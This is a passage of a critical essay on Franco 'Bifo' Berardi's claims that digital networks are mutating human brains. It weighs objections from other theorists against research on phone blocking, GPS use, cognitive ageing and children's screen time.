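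Few theorists report a failed prediction as plainly as Berardi does, but his explanation for the failure has little to do with brains. If having to work kept students from occupying their universities, then grants and lower rents would have given them more time to do so, and those can be won through ordinary politics. Berardi instead concludes that political action can no longer change the outcome. Three conferences couldn't have shown whether art and therapy do any better.

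Berardi's proposal leaves unclear what a reader should do. She could join a choir, start a reading group or learn her way around a new city without her phone. These would all fit the proposal and might do her good, but Berardi doesn't say how they would change the companies that design the network, or how she could tell whether her new rhythm had done more than give her a pleasant evening. He also calls for a "platform" on which millions of mental workers could organise themselves, and lists neuroengineering among its parts, but doesn't explain how this would differ from the devices he fears.

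### A friend's questions and two wider objections

The Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink was the official opponent, or examiner, at Berardi's doctoral defence in Helsinki on 23 October 2014. He mostly admired the thesis, calling it "theory-as-poetry at its best". But he noticed that Berardi, who had spent decades making media, from Radio Alice to the local television experiment Telestreet, now portrayed internet users as "receivers" who couldn't keep up and took drugs to cope. Lovink asked where the hacker fitted in, and whether hackers, designers and artists could invent new institutions together. This is a serious gap, because Berardi's way out depends on engineers and artists who can still build things.

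Lovink also described the politics of the thesis as "cataclysmic, not molecular". Guattari used "molecular" for small changes in how people live and desire, and chaosmosis would have to consist of such changes. Berardi describes the catastrophe in far more detail than the small changes.

The Italian philosopher Pasquinelli (2014) also names Berardi in *The Power of Abstraction and Its Antagonism*, responding to a 2010 essay in which Berardi urged mental workers to rediscover their "erotic, social body". Pasquinelli starts from the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who saw the symptoms of illness and injury as the organism's attempts to find new ways of functioning. Goldstein called this ability to go beyond the immediate situation abstraction. Pasquinelli concludes that people fall ill when they lose the power of abstraction, not when they use it too much, whereas Berardi blames abstraction for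 most of what is wrong. The objection also applies to Berardi's later essay, which ends with much the same appeal to rediscover the body.

Pasquinelli has a point. A delivery rider whose pay has fallen may think he is just too slow. If he compares his payslips with those of twenty other riders and sees the same drop in all of them, he has made an abstraction, and the riders have a reason to organise. He wouldn't have learned that by getting back in touch with his body. Pasquinelli also supports the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal that schools teach meditation and the defence of attention, perhaps in gym classes. This is a more specific remedy than any Berardi offers.

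Pasquinelli also objects to Virno's use of mirror neurons. Researchers in Parma recorded brain cells in monkeys that fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it watched another do so. Virno took this as proof that people share a "we" before they have a separate self, and Berardi's account of language eroding empathy builds on the same research. Pasquinelli thinks instead that primates first had to connect their own actions with those of others, which is already a kind of abstraction, and that empathy came from this. If so, abstraction made empathy possible and can't simply be opposed to it. But his account of how the connection arose is a guess, because the recordings show only that the cells respond to both events and don't establish which ability came first.

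In *Brain Theory Between Utopia and Dystopia*, the philosopher Charles Wolfe (2015) defends political interest in the brain but warns against giving it "an absolute saving power". He cites the sociologist Victoria Pitts-Taylor, who argues that society shapes every brain from the start, so plasticity is not a natural fact that people could free from society. Wolfe mentions Berardi only in a footnote on the word "semiocapital", so his criticism applies to "The Neuroplastic Dilemma" only by extension. If Pitts-Taylor is right, disentanglement could only replace one way of shaping brains with another, not uncover a free mind underneath the economic one, and Berardi would have to argue that his way is better.

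Wolfe also quotes the philosophers Jan Slaby and Shaun Gallagher, who observed that the self favoured by social neuroscience, with its empathy and social skill, closely matches the ideal corporate employee. A hotel that hires receptionists for their warmth will write empathy into the job description. Employers can therefore use empathy, though Berardi treats its recovery as a step out of the economy.

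### The cognitive automaton

In his later work, Berardi kept the argument about experience but stopped relying on plasticity. *(Sensitive) Consciousness and Time* (Berardi, 2019) again uses lived time and death to argue against Kurzweil, but doesn't mention neuroplasticity. Berardi defines intelligence as the ability to make choices that calculation can settle, and consciousness as the ability to make choices that it can't. For example, a judge can calculate the permitted range of a sentence, but not how much mercy to show. Berardi now prefers the word "sensibility" to "consciousness", and argues that competition rewards intelligence that sensibility doesn't slow down. This gives him a clearer reason to worry about machines than their lack of a self, because a company might prefer a judge or manager that never hesitated.

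*Game Over* (Berardi, 2019) appeared two months later. It is about the "global cognitive automaton", Berardi's name for the worldwide system of computation that has entered language and daily life. He describes the automaton as growing without end and never complete, so something still escapes it. But his main theme is now extinction rather than the self-organisation of mental workers, and he describes the way out only briefly, as "it is you, the unpredictable". He also recalls playing Space Invaders for hours in a Naples café and then staging a piece in 1983 in which the performers chanted that the machine always wins.

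In *Trauma and Disentanglement as a Neural Possibility*, an undated summary of a talk, Berardi had still looked to the brain for change, suggesting that a coming social trauma might transform the nervous system and that art and therapy could shape the result. He expressed the hope for solidarity among mental workers as a question. In Kunstkritikk's *What Is (Not) to Be Done*, an interview at his home in Bologna, he instead recommends demobilisation, "the withdrawal of all energy". Readers can at least act on this advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the dissertation, where he said that people who resist new communication devices only cut themselves off.

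In May 2023, Berardi (2023) wrote in the Spanish magazine *Ctxt* that the still unfinished automaton might one day remove the "chaotic factor" in the only way possible, by ending human society. This doesn't contradict his earlier claim that experience resists automation, since ending human society would not automate experience. But it removes the comfort he drew from that claim, because new possibilities can't keep opening up if no people are left.

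Berardi's readers have also taken up the new subject. In a thread about artificial intelligence on the nettime mailing list, *From Baudrillardian Superintelligence to Bifo's Pessismism* (Stalder, 2025) recommended another of Berardi's 2023 essays, on chaos and the cognitive automaton. Miss Read's *Chaos and the Automaton* announces a talk on his book of the same name, which covers events from the 2008 financial crisis and Occupy to Covid-19 and the Trump and Biden presidencies.

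## Can the change be undone? The claim and the brain research

Berardi's hopes for art and therapy depend on people still being able to influence what is happening to their minds, but he isn't sure they can. In the dissertation, he writes that the mutation "cannot be resisted, cannot be reversed". Fifteen pages later he describes an open contest over the nervous system, "the big game of the next decades". On the last page he admits that nobody can know whether imagination will still work "when cognitive wiring is set".

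Even if the change is irreversible, its outcome could still be open. A village that has grown into a city can't become a village again, but its people can decide what to build. Berardi raises a more serious doubt on the last page, where he suspects that the mutation may destroy the imagination needed to choose a direction. He also implies that the choice has a deadline, but doesn't say how anyone would recognise that the brain's wiring had become fixed.

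Berardi used the word "irreversible" in an interview with María Muñoz in Barcelona on 11 November 2017. A-Desk published the English version, *Franco “Bifo” Berardi. Times of Mutation* (2017), that December. In it he speaks of "a true genetic change in cultural forms", by which he means a change in the "psychic genealogy" of behaviour, or how it comes about, rather than in DNA. He hadn't given up, and ended the interview by saying that people should develop the machine in their own interest.

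"Irreversible" could mean that the change is fixed in a person's brain and would remain even if she threw away her phone. It could mean that parents pass the change on to their children. Or it could mean that the change removes the ability people need in order to want it undone. Berardi doesn't separate these claims, though they require very different evidence.

### What parents can pass on

Learning changes the connections in a person's brain, but not the genes they pass on to their children. A taxi driver may know every street in Naples, but her daughter has to learn them herself. For humans to evolve a shorter attention span, people with certain gene variants would have to have more children than others over many generations, and smartphones have been common for less than one generation. Some chemical marks on genes pass from parent to offspring in certain plants and animals, but nobody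 has shown that they transmit a habit like checking a phone.

Berardi's term "neuro-evolution" therefore conflates biology and culture. Learning to read, for example, changes the brain, and most adults in Italy have done it, but every six-year-old still has to start from the beginning. Literacy lasts because schools keep teaching it. In the same way, the effects of the network would last only as long as each new generation grew up with the network or something like it.

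People can still lose an ability for good without any change to their genes. When the last speakers of a language die and leave no records, their grandchildren have brains that could have learned it, but nobody can teach them. The same could happen to conjunction if no adults still practised it. This seems unlikely while parents still calm crying babies, but Berardi's case would be stronger if he argued that we could lose the people who teach conjunction, rather than that our brains are mutating.

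### How a change could seal itself

The self-sealing claim could hold even if no brains were damaged and no genes altered. For example, a boy who has never read anything longer than a message doesn't miss novels, because he has never been absorbed in one. He is glad when his school drops them, and when he becomes a teacher he sees no reason to bring them back. He could probably learn to enjoy a novel within a month, but he never tries, and each year he meets fewer people who might suggest it. If he had lost critical judgement instead, his position would be worse, because he would need that judgement to notice the loss.

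Berardi comes close to this argument when he discusses with A-Desk the false stories that circulated before the 2016 American election. Politicians have always lied, he says, but now "the collective mind is no longer able to criticise". He disagrees with Paul Horner, who spread many of the stories and thought people had become stupid. Berardi says they just don't care. But not caring is different from being unable to criticise. Someone who shares a story about a senator without wondering whether it is true may still check carefully that a flat exists before paying the deposit.

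Berardi's own account of suffering also suggests that the change is not completely sealed. People who are anxious and can't sleep have a reason to want a different life, even if they no longer remember one. The danger would be greatest once the adaptation stopped hurting, as in the moral anaesthesia he fears.

*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) cites survey results showing that half of American smartphone users, and over 80% of those under 30, worry that they use their phones too much. If the change already kept people from seeing it as a problem, those who grew up with phones should worry least. These users can at least see a problem, though wanting less screen time is far from wanting the society Berardi hopes for.

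### Does the brain rewire itself?

Research has to settle whether a change in one person's brain is permanent, and "rewiring" is a stronger word than the research supports. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that brain areas don't take on new functions even after blindness, amputation or stroke. They reviewed classic studies of animals and patients, many of which measured brain activity.

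In one experiment they discuss, researchers caused a small stroke in mice that destroyed the patch of cortex serving a single whisker. Neighbouring cells that had served other whiskers didn't switch to that one, though the usual account predicts that they would. Some of the neighbours had responded to that whisker all along, and their responses grew stronger only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mice to rely on the one that remained.

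Experiments on newborn ferrets are harder for Makin and Krakauer to explain. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the pathway that normally carries sound. The auditory cortex then responded to lines at different angles, as visual cortex does, and the grown ferrets used it to detect light. Makin and Krakauer reply that auditory cortex could detect a signal anyway, and that nobody showed the ferrets using their new sensitivity to angles. This reply may save their definition of reorganisation, but they accept that input to a very young brain can shape how it is organised.

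Makin and Krakauer don't discuss phones, and they acknowledge that the idea they dispute is widely accepted. But if they are right that losing a hand can't reorganise the brain, a stream of messages is unlikely to do so. In their view, plasticity mostly strengthens and weakens existing connections, as when someone practises the piano. Using the network could still train people in bad habits, but it wouldn't rebuild their brains. Their view also limits Berardi's hope, since people trying to recover empathy would have to do so through practice, within the same inherited brain structure.

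### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo and colleagues tested more directly whether people can undo an effect of their phones. They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada, with an average age of 32, who agreed to block their phones' internet access for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group started at once, and the other served as a comparison for two weeks before doing the same.

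The researchers measured sustained attention by having participants watch a series of pictures for about five minutes and press a key for every city but not for the occasional mountain. The first group's accuracy score rose from 2.75 to 2.91 during the block, while the waiting group's hardly changed. When the waiting group began its own block, its score rose from 2.81 to 3.00. These gains are small, though the researchers compare them with the attention people lose over ten years of ageing. Two weeks after the first group got its mobile internet back, its score had fallen only to 2.85.

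Mood and mental health improved more than attention. Participants spent more time outdoors and with other people, which helped explain why they felt better but not why they concentrated better.

The participants knew what the study was about, and 83% of them were already keen to use their phones less. The waiting group reported fewer lapses of attention before it had blocked anything, which suggests that expectations influenced what people said about themselves. The picture test showed no early improvement of this kind, so it is the better evidence. About a third of the participants dropped out, and those who stayed had started with better attention than those who left.

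The trial measured behaviour and took no brain scans. It is evidence against the idea that phones permanently change an adult's brain in ways that impair attention, since these adults regained some attention within a fortnight. But most people in their thirties had grown up before smartphones were common, so the trial can't settle Berardi's main worry, about people who have lived among screens since early childhood.

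The study also showed how hard it is for people to disconnect. Only 266 of the 467 participants set up the block, and 119 kept it on for at least ten of the fourteen days. They were paid either way, so some may not have bothered, and others may have needed to use a map or their bank. Berardi could take these numbers as proof of the network's hold, but most participants wanted to cut down, even though they failed, and people in a self-sealing world would have seen no reason to sign up.

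Adrian Ward, one of the researchers, suggests in McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* that a workplace could vote on such limits. Going offline then wouldn't cut a worker off in the way Berardi feared, because her colleagues would be offline too.

Ward had earlier proposed the "brain drain" effect, in which a phone lying on the desk takes up some of its owner's attention even when she ignores it. Pileggi, Manara and colleagues write in *Smartphone and Cognitive Processes* that most attempts to repeat the finding have failed. *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions*, a meta-analysis, finds little reason to think that removing phones completely would improve performance at work, although Castelo and colleagues cite other meta-analyses that found a small effect. Even if the effect is real, it is a poor example of a lasting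 mutation, since the owner could end it by leaving the phone in another room.

### Finding the way without help

Berardi put his prediction about the sense of direction most strongly in *The New Game*, a September 2013 lecture in Vancouver, where he said that this sense would be "obliterated in the human mind" within a generation.

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 young drivers in Montreal. The drivers estimated how many hours they had used satellite navigation in their lives, then looked for objects in virtual mazes surrounded by mountains, trees and other landmarks. Some people remember where a path lies in relation to the landmarks, which depends on a brain region called the hippocampus. Others learn a fixed response, such as turning left when they see pyramids. To tell the two apart, the researchers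 changed which paths appeared side by side, so that the fixed response led to the wrong path.

Drivers who had used satellite navigation more noticed fewer landmarks, drew poorer maps and relied a little less on the relations between places. But the correlations were weak, at 0.20 to 0.26, so past use accounted for about 4 to 7% of the differences between drivers. The heavier users learned the mazes about as quickly as the other drivers.

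Three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime had declined more. The correlation between use and decline was 0.68 on one part of the maze test and 0.52 on map drawing. With only 13 drivers, these estimates are imprecise, and the true value of the larger correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.10 to 0.91.

Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that satellite navigation caused the decline, because heavy users rated their sense of direction no lower than other drivers rated theirs. That reasoning works only if people can judge their sense of direction accurately, but in this sample, drivers who rated themselves highly did slightly worse on part of the maze test. People with weaker spatial memory may therefore have used satellite navigation more without realising why.

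Whether people study a map or follow spoken directions may matter here too. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *How is GPS used?* that researchers have paid little attention to such differences.

The Montreal study also measured only behaviour. It gives some support to the idea that people lose a skill when they rely on a device for it, but it doesn't show that the skill is disappearing or that the loss is permanent. To test whether it is permanent, researchers would have to get heavy users to stop using the device for some months and then try the mazes again.

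### Older and younger brains

If digital technology slowly damaged the brain, the damage should by now be visible in older people who have used it for years. In *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, Benge and Scullin (2025) compared this "digital dementia" hypothesis with the opposite "technological reserve" hypothesis, that using technology encourages behaviour that preserves the mind. They combined 57 observational studies of 411,430 adults over 50 (HealthDay, *Digital technology linked to lower rates of cognitive decline*, 2025).

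People who used technology more had 58% lower odds of cognitive decline and a 26% lower rate of decline over time, according to Medical Dialogues' *Meta-Analysis Shows Using Gadgets May Benefit Older Brains*. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that the differences remained after the researchers allowed for health and social background.

The technology may not have protected anyone, since people who are starting to forget things may also give up online banking. Most of these people also first used computers as adults, after their brains had matured, so the results are weak evidence about childhood. They are still a problem for Berardi, who listed Alzheimer's disease among the signs that the disturbance had reached the brain's "hardware". If digital media were a major cause of decline, older people who used them should do worse than those who didn't, but they do better.

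Children are a better test of his argument. Berardi told A-Desk he had read that 80% of two-year-olds spend four hours a day in front of a screen, but he didn't name a source. The American ABCD study has followed almost 12,000 children from the age of nine or ten, scanning their brains repeatedly. *Screen Time Is Associated with Altered Neural Maturation* uses those scans to study the structure of 13 brain regions involved in self-control and reward, and links screen time to differences in how the brain matures. Such differences aren't necessarily harmful, and screens may not be the cause, since children who spend more time on them may also sleep less or live in poorer homes.

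Other research on young people is just as hard to interpret. *Association of screen time with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder symptoms and their development* notes that several studies found links between screen time and the disorder that were too weak to matter clinically. *Neurocognitive and brain structure correlates of reading and television habits* points out that people generally think reading is good for young brains and television is bad for them, but that there is no conclusive evidence from large populations. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Smartphone checking during school hours linked to impaired cognitive control* (2026) reports that teenagers who often check their phones at school have weaker self-control. That study measured the teenagers' behaviour at only one stage of their lives, so the weaker self-control may have come first.

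None of this shows whether a difference in a child's brain would last. To find out, researchers would need to follow children whose screen time had fallen sharply and see whether their later scans came to look like those of children who had never used screens much.

### The whole society

Berardi would probably object that these studies examine individuals, while his subject is how a whole society communicates. In Vancouver, he spoke of "the social and collective brain". A woman who blocks her phone's internet for a fortnight still lives among people who use theirs. Her friends arrange dinner in a group chat, and her landlord wants the rent through an app. If the network has made everyone less patient, a trial that compares two groups in the same society may miss the effect, just as a study of smokers and non-smokers in one city would miss the harm from the smog they all breathe.

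This objection to the trial is fair, but it weakens the claim about brains. A society has no nervous system to scan, and if the harm lies in how people have to communicate, Berardi can describe it without mentioning neurons. He does so in the same lecture when he blames insecure work for the failure of recent protests, much as he blamed students' jobs for the occupations that never happened.

The reply also makes his theory hard to test. If an individual's suffering counts as evidence for it but an individual's recovery doesn't count against it, Berardi needs to say what would. Researchers could test the theory on whole populations by comparing regions that got fast mobile internet early with similar regions that got it late, or by giving the same attention test to twenty-year-olds every decade. His prediction about orientation is specific enough to check in this way. He made it in 2013 and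 allowed a generation for it to come true, so around 2040 researchers could test whether young adults can find their way around an unfamiliar city without their phones.
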